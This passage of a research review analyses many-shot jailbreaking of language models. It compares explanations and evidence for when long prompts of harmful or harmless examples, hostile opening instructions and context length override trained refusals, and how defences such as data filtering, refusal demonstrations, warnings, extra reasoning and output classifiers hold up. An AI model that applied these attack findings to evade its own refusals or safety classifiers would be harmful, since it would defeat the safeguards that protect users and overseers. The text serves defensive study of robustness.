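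For the other tests, nobody knows whether the line stays flat beyond 48 shots or its slope becomes negative again. Ackerman and Panickssery consider a negative slope less likely because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope with hundreds of shots, but those measurements were on models without this training. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arose.

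A flat line also can't show which part of the power law changed, because a higher floor and a lower exponent look much the same over such a short range. Either would be a lasting fix if it held for longer prompts.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Behaviour Expectation Bounds also leave open the remedy of removing the harmful behaviour from the model altogether, but fine-tuning rarely achieves this. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards. They instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pretraining data.

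The filter targeted biological knowledge that could help someone develop a weapon, measured with a public set of proxy questions. A list of keywords flagged possibly relevant documents. In one version, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of pretraining documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

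The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models scored at about chance on questions that did not list possible answers, with no apparent loss of ability in other subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. This is strong evidence that they lacked the knowledge, because a model that still had it should have recovered it quickly.

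Prompts were more effective at getting around the filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 questions and their answers in the prompt, the filtered models still did worse on the proxy questions than an unfiltered model, as intended. But filtering gave weaker protection here than circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Combining the two gave better protection than either alone.

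The team then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, so their lack of knowledge did not stop them from using harmful information that someone else supplied. Models with circuit breaking did worse even with the abstract in the prompt. None of the safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a prompt.

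In the Bayesian formula, filtering lowers p₁, the probability of a correct harmful answer under "comply". It has no direct effect on the probability that the assistant tries to comply. A many-shot prompt could still get the assistant to try, but its answers would be wrong or useless unless the prompt supplied the facts. An attacker who can supply all the facts may gain little from the model, but one who has only some of them could still benefit from its help combining or applying them.

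These experiments do not test the formal bounds directly. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models no chat or refusal training and measured whether they knew the answers. The filters also targeted one technical subject. Filtering is harder to apply to insults or deception, because a model must understand them to follow a novel or help someone spot a scam. For such behaviour, a developer may have more success changing what the assistant tends to do.

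### Shaping the assistant in pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that approach by changing the discussion of AI systems in the training data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

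The test described situations such as designing a successor model and asked an "AI assistant" to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. One set of questions came from articles and a second set came from textbooks. The team had written artificial documents only about the situations in the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

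| Pretraining data | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Many of the added documents showed an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so the model became well-behaved even though it had read about harmful actions. Tice and colleagues also cite research in which models that saw toxic text in pretraining ended up safer because they had learned to represent it. To shape a model's dispositions, adding text about how a good assistant responds may therefore work better than removing text.

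All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained with good examples chose misaligned actions on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained with ordinary data. The pretraining documents therefore changed the assistant's behaviour in a way that fine-tuning did not erase, although they did not discuss refusals directly.

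The bad examples had a less consistent effect. When they appeared throughout pretraining, the fine-tuned model was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target. But some models given bad examples later in training remained more misaligned after fine-tuning.

The good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The team trained only one model per condition, because training each one took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, though the drop from 45% to 9% is too large to dismiss easily.

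Tice and colleagues call the quantity they changed the "alignment prior", the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when it plays a given persona. Their questions contained no series of harmful examples, so the results measure the starting level, not the effect of additional shots. The team also asked what an AI system would do in unusual situations, not whether it would refuse a harmful request. They have released the models, so other researchers could measure whether the good examples changed the exponent. The models' 16,384-token window would hold about 50 shots of 300 tokens each.

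Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning can displace the new disposition. Pretraining on good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data.

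## Experiments that change the prompt

Researchers can also change the prompt without changing the model. If harmful examples override refusals because they are evidence for compliance, harmless text of the same length should have little effect, and examples of refusal should make the model refuse more often. In practice, harmless text sometimes weakens refusals too, and an example of refusal strengthens them far more in some positions in the prompt than in others.

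### Harmless text in place of harmful examples

*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt had an opening instruction, a body of up to about 128,000 tokens, and one of 50 harmful requests. The team ran each condition five times, with the body in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

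The body could contain harmful questions and answers, ordinary questions and answers, one example repeated many times, essays by Paul Graham, or Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 70B answered harmfully. Each example was about 256 tokens long, so the first column corresponds to 2 examples and the last to 512. With no body, the rate was 2–3%.

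| Body of the prompt | 512 tokens | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 49 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 85 |
| Harmless examples | 90 | 90 | 45 | 1 | 33 |
| One harmless example, repeated | 63 | 52 | 68 | 32 | 85 |
| Essays | 3 | 21 | 91 | 47 | 15 |
| Meaningless prose | 2 | 47 | 56 | 28 | 95 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 25 | 61 | 47 | 0 | 76 |

Harmless and meaningless text often weakened refusals as much as harmful examples did, and sometimes more. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered at most 10% of requests after the harmful examples in the table, but up to 22% after the harmless ones and 44% after essays. Other harmful text weakened its refusals more than the harmful examples in the table did, with a peak of 33% when the prompt repeated one harmful example.

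Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the context is the main factor. They compared prompts made of 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short harmful examples. At the full length, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 80–88% of requests whichever set was used. But the rates differed more at shorter lengths. At about 8,000 tokens, the model complied with 68% of requests after 128 short examples, compared with 2% after 32 medium ones and 6% after 8 long ones.

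The table doesn't fit a simple effect of length either. Most of the rates rise, fall and rise again as the prompt grows, and at 128,000 tokens they range from 15% for essays to 95% for meaningless prose. At that length, Qwen 2.5 7B shows a different pattern. It complied with 87% of requests after harmful examples, 71% after harmless ones and 68% after essays, but only 18% after meaningless prose and less than 10% after one example repeated. In Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 different harmful examples led to 31% compliance, while one harmful example repeated 512 times led to 1%. The text's content clearly matters, even though harmful text does not always have the largest effect.

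The rates are also less precise than they look. With 50 requests, the standard error is about 7 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. The published error bars measure only the variation between the five orders, which is often zero. For example, Llama 3.2 3B scored 36% in all five runs with two harmful examples, which would be surprising if each run had used different examples. With a single harmful example from the set used for repetition, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 32% with a standard deviation of 31 points, apparently because the runs used different examples, so the choice of example can change the result a great deal.

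### Why harmless text should not be evidence

An assistant that refuses harmful requests still answers harmless questions, so a harmless example is about equally probable under "comply" and "refuse" and should provide almost no evidence for either. Yet a single harmless example raised Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rate from 3% to 83%. If we treat that rate as the posterior probability of "comply", the example added 5.1 nats to the log odds, more than the 3.3 nats that a single harmful example added.

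The Bayesian account could explain a slow change over hundreds of harmless examples. A cautious assistant refuses some harmless questions, so a long run of answers suggests a less cautious one. If the cautious assistant declines 1% of harmless questions, each answer adds 0.01 nats of evidence for the less cautious one, and 512 answers add 5.1. But this cannot explain a jump after one example, or the effect of meaningless prose, which contains no assistant. The persona account also cannot explain the effects of essays and placeholder text, because neither shows a reckless character.

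However, Llama may be a misleading model for this comparison. Kim and colleagues also tested the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning, and found that harmful examples produced more harmful answers than harmless ones did, as the evidence-based accounts predict. After instruction tuning, the harmless examples produced more. Meta has reported using fine-tuning to defend Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the tuned model may have learned to treat a series of harmful answers as a reason to refuse. Harmful examples would then push the model toward both compliance and refusal, and comparing them with harmless text would understate how much evidence for compliance they contain.

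### The hostile instruction in the main tests

All the results above come from prompts that opened by assigning the model a role without safety rules. Kim and colleagues chose this opening because it showed the rise, fall and second rise most clearly. They also tested harmful examples after an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, and the results were very different. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

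| Model | Up to 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0–2 | 6 | 4 | 78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0–2 | 2 | 10 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0–2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

With the ordinary instruction, the models almost never complied until the prompt approached its maximum length, so the early rise in compliance depended on the hostile instruction. That instruction had little effect on Llama 3.1 70B by itself, but it did give the model a reason to comply. Harmless text may have weakened the model's resistance to the instruction without providing any evidence of its own. If so, the Bayesian account still has to explain the weaker resistance, but it doesn't have to treat placeholder text as evidence about the assistant.

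The published results for harmless and meaningless text all use the hostile instruction. A test with the ordinary instruction is still needed to show whether such text can weaken refusals when nothing else in the prompt favours compliance.

The position of the instruction could also explain why the rates fall in the middle of the range. The instruction came first, so each addition to the body moved it further from the request and may have reduced its influence. Consistent with this, when an explicit jailbreak was in the same position, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 93% of requests after two harmful examples, but to none after 16. Under the simple Bayesian sum, the 14 extra examples should have made compliance more likely. The second rise near the maximum length needs another explanation, because it also occurs with the ordinary instruction.

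The choice of requests also affects the results. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models refused when given each one alone after the ordinary instruction. The compliance rate under that instruction therefore started near zero by design, and anything that disturbed the models' answers could only raise it. This selection probably had little effect, because the rates stayed near zero with up to 64 examples. But the results apply to clearly harmful requests, and models may respond differently to borderline ones.

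### Length as a rival explanation

The length effect is a weakening of refusals caused by the amount of text in the prompt, whatever the text says. It could arise if safety training uses mostly short prompts and so includes few examples of refusing after a long one. It could also arise because a standard attention head distributes a fixed total weight over all earlier tokens, so irrelevant text can take weight away from the request.

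Suppose a request has 20 tokens, and an attention head gives each of them 148 times as much weight as a filler token. With 1,000 filler tokens, the request receives 2,960/3,960, or 75%, of the head's attention. With 100,000, it receives 3%. Real models have many heads, and some may focus more sharply, so this calculation shows only that dilution is possible.

Dilution could produce a power law. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues point out that a head's attention to the marker at the start of the text shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. In their toy model, this alone makes the success rate approach its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, whatever the examples contain.

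Length may also explain some of the measured fall in NLL. Kim and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily with more examples, while the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They argue that NLL tends to fall in longer contexts anyway. The model may be learning the format and style of the answers, which raises the probability of a harmful answer but still leaves it low. A falling NLL curve therefore does not by itself show that refusals are about to fail.

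### Refusals in other long contexts

Only a few studies measure how length affects refusals when the prompt doesn't contain a series of harmful examples. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for models that use tools. To isolate the effect of padding, the main experiments used the easiest version of the tasks, which included detailed instructions and hints and drew the fewest refusals. In preliminary runs, performance began to drop sharply at about 100,000 tokens and soon approached zero.

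This makes success rates in long prompts harder to interpret, because a model may lose its ability to carry out a harmful task as well as its tendency to refuse. Harm scores based on completed steps could then fall even if the model refused less often. The tests by Kim and colleagues could have the opposite error. Their judge's instructions emphasised whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused answer that did not refuse might count as harmful. This could explain some of the jump near 128,000 tokens.

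Internal measurements provide more direct evidence of a length effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that as the reasoning text in the context grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, activity along the refusal direction in Qwen3-14B weakened for harmful requests but barely changed for harmless ones. This suggests that the refusal signal can weaken without a series of harmful answers. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* found that harmful examples gradually move the internal representation of a request away from the region associated with refusal. The paper attributes this movement to the harmful content, but length may also have contributed, since the experiment had no comparison with harmless text of the same length.

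Longer contexts sometimes make models less willing to answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions that contained a false assumption and found that models declined to answer more often as the context grew. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at about 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000. These questions were not harmful, however, and declining to answer a confusing question may have little in common with refusing to help with a crime.

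Length also cannot explain why examples of insults made Claude 2.0 insult users. There was no refusal to override in that test, and extra text alone would not make the model rude. Length more plausibly explains the loss of refusals than the appearance of a specific new behaviour.

### Whether examples on one topic affect another

Anil and colleagues found further evidence that content matters when they changed the topic of the examples. They asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception. The attack failed when all the preceding examples concerned discrimination, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception.

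If the prompts were of similar length, the amount of text cannot explain this difference. The persona account predicts it, and so does the Bayesian account if its hypotheses include assistants that comply only on some topics.

One simpler explanation is that a varied set is more likely to contain something close to the final request, such as an example about fraud when the request involves deception. The form of the answers may also matter. In the paper's sample of the data, the discriminatory answer is a prose argument, while the answers in the other categories are numbered steps. Claude may have failed to transfer the behaviour because the examples showed the wrong kind of answer, not because they covered too few topics.

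When the team left each of the four categories out of the examples in turn, the attack also became less effective on most of the omitted categories, although it still improved steadily with more examples. Diverse examples seem to let the effect spread to new topics. On HarmBench, however, examples from the same category as the request raised the success rate, especially when there were few examples.

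Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for diverse examples. They compared a mixed set with six sets that each covered one topic, such as cybercrime or privacy. At the maximum prompt length, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 85% of requests after the mixed set and with 43% to 100% after the single-topic sets. They suggest that their results differ from those of Anil and colleagues because the examples came from different sources. Kim and colleagues took theirs from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no safety training. If an attack works by showing a model harmful patterns it has not seen before, familiar examples might have little effect, however varied they are.

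This explanation is uncertain, because some of the public datasets contained only questions, and Kim and colleagues used an uncensored model to write the answers for their single-topic sets. Their test also differed in that it used a mixture of requests and did not hold out a topic, so it did not measure transfer to a new one. Harmless text weakened refusals under the same hostile instruction, so the topic of the harmful examples may have had little room to weaken them further.

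### Adding refusals and warnings

Evidence for refusal should counteract evidence for compliance. Anil and colleagues tested this with two additions to prompts that contained 205 harmful examples. The first put 20 harmful questions with Claude 2.0's own refusals at the start of the prompt. The second put a warning at both the start and the end that the question might be an attempt to trick the model and that it was free to refuse.

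The refusals lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warnings lowered it to 2%. The paper's main text gives these figures for requests about deception, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all categories. The appendix is probably right, since the success rate at 205 shots in the main experiment was 73% for deception but averaged 59% across the four categories, which is closer to the 61% baseline here.

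*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested different positions for a single refusal in prompts to Llama 3.1 8B. Its defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed example of a harmful question and its refusal after the final request. The researchers also tried the same example at the start of the prompt and in the middle of the harmful examples. The table combines the two studies and converts each change in the success rate into a change in log odds.

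| Addition to the prompt | Harmful examples | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Change in log odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals at the start | 205 | 61 | 54 | -0.3 |
| Warnings at the start and end | 205 | 61 | 2 | -4.3 |
| 1 refusal at the start | 32 | 63.5 | 58.0 | -0.2 |
| 1 refusal in the middle | 32 | 63.5 | 42.5 | -0.9 |
| 1 refusal after the request | 32 | 63.5 | 4.2 | -3.7 |

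The SafeEnd paper gives the 63.5% baseline for 32 harmful examples in one place and for 64 in another, so the exact number used in the tests is unclear. By contrast, Kim and colleagues recorded no harmful answers from the same model after 32 or 64 harmful examples with the ordinary instruction. The two teams used different examples, requests and judges, and any of these could explain the gap. The gap is further evidence that the number of tokens alone does not determine whether a prompt overrides refusals.

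### Whether counting evidence is enough

Simple counting can explain the small effect of the 20 refusals in Claude 2.0. If each refusal cancels one harmful example, 20 refusals leave the equivalent of 185 examples. Interpolating between the average success rates at 128 and 205 shots gives an expected drop of about 3 percentage points. The measured drop was 7 points, but each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between the expected and measured drops could be due to chance.

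But this works only if a refusal is weak evidence that the assistant isn't fully compliant. If a fully compliant assistant almost never refuses, 20 refusals should have stopped the attack. The position test is even harder to explain by counting, because a count doesn't depend on order, yet one refusal had about 16 times as much effect after the request as at the start.

SafeEnd kept the attack success rate at or below about 4% in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the number of harmful examples in the prompt rose from 32 to 256. Counting would instead predict that a single refusal matters less as harmful examples accumulate. Without the defence, Qwen's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5% over the same range, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 examples.

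A Bayesian model can explain the position effect if it allows the assistant to switch between complying and refusing during the conversation. Recent answers are then better evidence about the next answer than old ones are. Suppose the chance of a switch is 0.5% at each exchange. The log odds that the assistant will comply next cannot exceed ln(0.995/0.005), or 5.3 nats, however many harmful examples come first. One refusal at the end that provides 6 nats of evidence would therefore outweigh any number of harmful examples, while a refusal at the start would have almost no effect after hundreds of exchanges. Neither study fitted such a model, so this shows only that the position effect is compatible with Bayesian inference.

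The position effect also fits the other accounts. The persona account would predict it, given Lu and colleagues' finding that where a model falls on the Assistant Axis depends mainly on the latest user message. In the shallow-alignment account, a refusal just before the answer could make the model more likely to begin with similar words. The result is therefore a stronger argument against simple addition of evidence than for any one account.

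*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* explains SafeEnd through implicit gradient descent, as a corrective update that moves the representation of the request back to the harmful region. This cannot be quite right for the position that worked best, which is after the request. The internal state at each token in these models depends only on earlier text, so an example placed there can change only what the model writes next, not how it represented the request. The paper's approximate formula also adds the harmful and safe updates, so it does not predict that position matters.

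Placing the example after the harmful request means that the request is no longer the last question in the prompt. The model might treat the request as already dealt with, or take the example's refusal as the answer to it. Results on harmless questions make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.8% on a set of mathematics problems with the same example at the end, and 78.1% without it. On another test, it wrongly refused about 9% of harmless requests in both cases, so it was evidently still answering the original question. A useful control would place a harmless example after a harmful request, to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of moving the request.

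The written warnings combine recency with an explicit instruction, so the 2% success rate does not show how much each contributes. One recent refusal had a similar effect in Llama without any instruction, which suggests that recency alone could be enough. Instructions also matter. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, asking the model to keep to the earlier pattern had a large effect. In Kim and colleagues' tests, most of the effect of short and medium prompts disappeared when the opening instruction did not discourage refusal.

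Chat training teaches a model to act on instructions rather than only treat them as clues about the kind of document it is reading. A Bayesian account can represent this by assigning a warning a very large likelihood ratio, but it gives no reason to expect a short warning to outweigh 205 examples. Testing the same warning at the start alone, at the end alone and in the middle would show how much of its effect depends on position. Anil and colleagues tested only warnings placed at both the start and the end. They left it to future work to test whether the warnings make the model less useful for harmless requests.

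## Results on recent models and safeguards

Published data on how compliance changes with the number of shots are hard to find for the frontier models of 2026. Most evidence on recent models comes from tests that used long filler text or automated attackers that hold a conversation, although one OpenAI study from January 2025 did include many-shot prompts. Developers also place separate classifiers around their models, so a product can resist an attack that would succeed against the model alone.

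### Refusals in long prompts

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, most from 2025, in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* In the control condition, each prompt contained one of 100 openly harmful requests in full, either without filler or somewhere in a long stretch of text from books. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for some of the models.

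| Model | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 96 | 95 |

Kim and colleagues found that harmless text weakened refusals, but only in prompts that opened with a hostile instruction. Fu and colleagues used each model's default system prompt, and at 64,000 tokens only Gemini 3 Flash lost more than nine points. The length effect therefore seems small in most of these models, at least up to that length, though the sharpest rise that Kim and colleagues measured was near 128,000 tokens.

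These scores may make the models look safer than they are. The judge counted a response as unsafe only if it received the highest of five marks for fulfilling the request, so a partly harmful answer counted as safe. A model could also score as safe by overlooking the request. When the researchers replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones, GPT-oss-20b handled 95% correctly without filler but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safety score at that length may therefore be partly due to missed requests. When the prompt only implied a harmful aim, the average safety score for the 15 models was 55% without filler and 42% at 64,000 tokens.

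Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) report in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that a few plain question-and-answer examples had no effect on GPT-5.4, although some other uses of examples did. Six of the ten OpenAI models they tested were unaffected. Claude 2.0 also withstood five plain examples but not 256, so resistance to short prompts is weak evidence of resistance to long ones.

OpenAI's own results suggest that its September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is much better at refusing harmful requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests in one test, compared with 94.3% for Sol. Astra answered slightly fewer harmless biology requests, 97.8% compared with 98.9%. These figures exclude the product's other safeguards, but they are not broken down by prompt length.

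The card also describes two jailbreak tests. One uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, half of them written by an attacker model that was not used to produce Astra's training data. The other uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it resists every attempt. This is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time. Astra improved on earlier models in both tests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the gain extends to "longer trajectories".

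Better multi-turn results do not show that the many-shot curve has become flatter, because the model writes its own replies in a multi-turn attack, while the attacker writes both sides of a many-shot prompt.

### More reasoning before the answer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether models resist attacks better when they reason for longer before answering. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied the amount of reasoning and the number of tokens in the many-shot attack. They did not train the models to resist the attacks.

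In the clearest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked part of the prompt, which contained many examples of one kind of wrong answer, such as the correct result plus one. More examples made the attack more successful, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one exception, where the wrong answers were seven times the correct one, a little reasoning at first made the attack more successful, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the pattern.

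The results for harmful requests were less encouraging. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% on a reworded set, and extra reasoning did not clearly help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since even people often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. They reached this explanation after examining the responses, so it needs a separate test. The mathematics tests measured whether the models obeyed an instruction to ignore some text, which is different from a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

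Another experiment did find that more reasoning helped the model refuse. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were all close to 16, so the improvement was not steady. The participants devised their attacks by hand and did not use many-shot prompts.

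Extra reasoning does not seem to replace safety training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that it adds more robustness when a model is already robust and when the parts of an attack resemble the training data. Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning raised GPT-oss-120b's safety score for implied harmful aims at 64,000 tokens from 12% to 40% and then to 63%, but more than a third of responses were still unsafe at the highest setting.

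### What each account makes of reasoning

Reasoning is a problem for the simplest Bayesian account. An ideal Bayesian has already drawn every conclusion the prompt supports, so its own reasoning gives it no new evidence. Its probability of complying should therefore stay the same on average, as in the martingale test. The fall towards zero in the mathematics tests contradicts this prediction.

One plausible defense of the account is that a model has limited computation and uses the evidence poorly when it answers immediately. With more time to reason, it might give proper weight to the instruction to ignore the examples, or infer that someone else wrote them. To predict compliance, the formula would then need a term for the amount of reasoning, in addition to the prior and the number of shots.

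Behaviour Expectation Bounds apply to reasoning in principle, because the model generates it as text. However, Theorem 1 assumes that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after any text, including its own reasoning, so once that component has nearly all the weight, further reasoning cannot make the model behave well. A model that would follow the examples if it answered immediately, but rejects them after reasoning, does not fit this assumption. Such a model is only limited evidence against the theorem, though, because a longer prompt might still succeed. With the amount of reasoning fixed, adding examples did make the attack on mathematics problems more successful.

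Under the persona account, the effect of reasoning depends on which character does it. The default Assistant might notice that the earlier answers are out of character and refuse, but a reckless character would presumably find reasons to comply, so more reasoning would not make refusal more likely.

Researchers could look for this difference in the reasoning itself. Fu and colleagues examined the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b on prompts that implied a harmful aim. The model failed to recognise the harm in 73% of cases with little reasoning and in 13% with the most reasoning. Most of these failures look like oversights rather than the choices of a character who knows the request is harmful and helps anyway. But the prompts contained no examples of a misbehaving assistant, so they did little to make the model change character.

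In the shallow-alignment account, reasoning moves the decision to refuse past the first tokens the model writes, since those tokens now begin its reasoning instead of its answer. A long prompt therefore has to influence the reasoning as well as the opening words of the answer. ShallowDefend used a similar arrangement in small models, with an assessment before the decision. If the account is correct, the protection should weaken when an attacker makes the model skip most of its reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tried this with 64-shot prompts and found o1-mini much more vulnerable than o1-preview. That result is consistent with the account, but also with any other account in which reasoning helps.

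Reasoning might counter the length effect by restating the request close to the answer. But it also lengthens the context, and in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* the internal refusal signal weakened as the reasoning text grew. The effect of reasoning on refusal must therefore depend on its content as well as its length.

### Classifiers outside the model

Many products no longer rely on the model alone. OpenAI says it protects against cyber misuse in layers: trained refusals in the model, classifiers around it, and later detection of abuse. A classifier here is a separate system that checks the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks what it flags as harmful.

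*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The paper says the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. The reason is that the shots work by changing what the model is likely to write, while the output classifier reads only the answer, not the shots.

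For a system that checks answers, the probability that a harmful response reaches the user is:

P(harmful response delivered) = P(model writes it) × P(classifier misses it | model writes it)

Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about 59% of the forbidden requests after 205 shots. If a classifier blocked all but 1% of those answers, harmful answers would reach the user for about 0.6% of the requests. A longer prompt that made the model comply every time would raise this only to 1%, unless it also made the answers harder for the classifier to recognise.

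Behaviour Expectation Bounds do not rule this out, because they describe how a prompt reweights the components of the model's own distribution, and the classifier is not one of those components. A product could therefore be robust even if a long prompt can always override the model inside it. But the classifier has weaknesses too, and attackers can look for harmful answers that it does not recognise.

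Some attackers did this by disguising the answers. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that reads each answer together with the prompt, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate halved, but these counts are so small that a gap at least this large in the new design's favour would occur about one time in four even if both designs were equally weak.

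Because the classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model, the shots in the prompt could influence it too. Its training to label conversations rather than continue them should make it less likely to copy the examples, but this would need testing with prompts of different lengths.

The final version also flags less real traffic and needs much less computation. The 2025 system blocked 0.38% of real traffic, while the new one flagged 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably real attacks, so the rate of false refusals should be lower still. The 2025 system required 23% more computation. The classifier that reads answers with their prompts used about 50% more than that older design, and the final system reduced this by a factor of more than 40. Starting from the 23% figure, this works out at just under 1% of extra computation.

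Part of the reduction in computation comes from a two-stage design, in which a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. A more efficient classifier cut computation by a factor of three by itself, and by a factor of 5.4 when combined with this design. The final system cut the remaining computation by a factor of eight with linear classifiers applied to the protected model's internal state. One of these is the first stage, and the second stage combines another with a separate model. The protection therefore depends partly on the model it protects, so a long prompt that changes how the model represents a request could also affect what the first stage detects.

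In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the system is robust on the dangerous topics tested, but not that it is immune. Experts outside the main testing programme broke an intermediate version after considerable effort with automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the strongest known attack on deployed classifiers evades them almost perfectly and barely reduces the quality of the model's answers.

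### What tests of a whole product cannot show

Suppose two companies use the same highly effective classifier. One company's model complies more often as the number of shots grows, while the other's always refuses. A tester who sees only the final responses would find almost no harmful answers from either product and could not tell which model the added shots affected.

An input classifier can recognise a prompt with 200 harmful examples more easily than one with five. As the number of shots increases, the product could therefore block more attacks even as the model inside it becomes more likely to comply. The exponent of a power law fitted to the product's success rates would describe the model and classifier together, not the model's in-context learning.

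When an attack gets through, the tester learns that every layer failed, but not whether the model inferred that the assistant was compliant, changed persona or merely began its answer with the wrong words. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra without its production safeguards are more informative because they isolate the model. But testers cannot tell from a refusal rate whether training changed the prior, the floor or the exponent. To find out, they would need to measure the NLL of harmful answers at many prompt lengths, in versions of the model from before and after safety training, with the amount of reasoning held fixed. Outside researchers can do this for models with public weights, but for closed models they depend on the developer.
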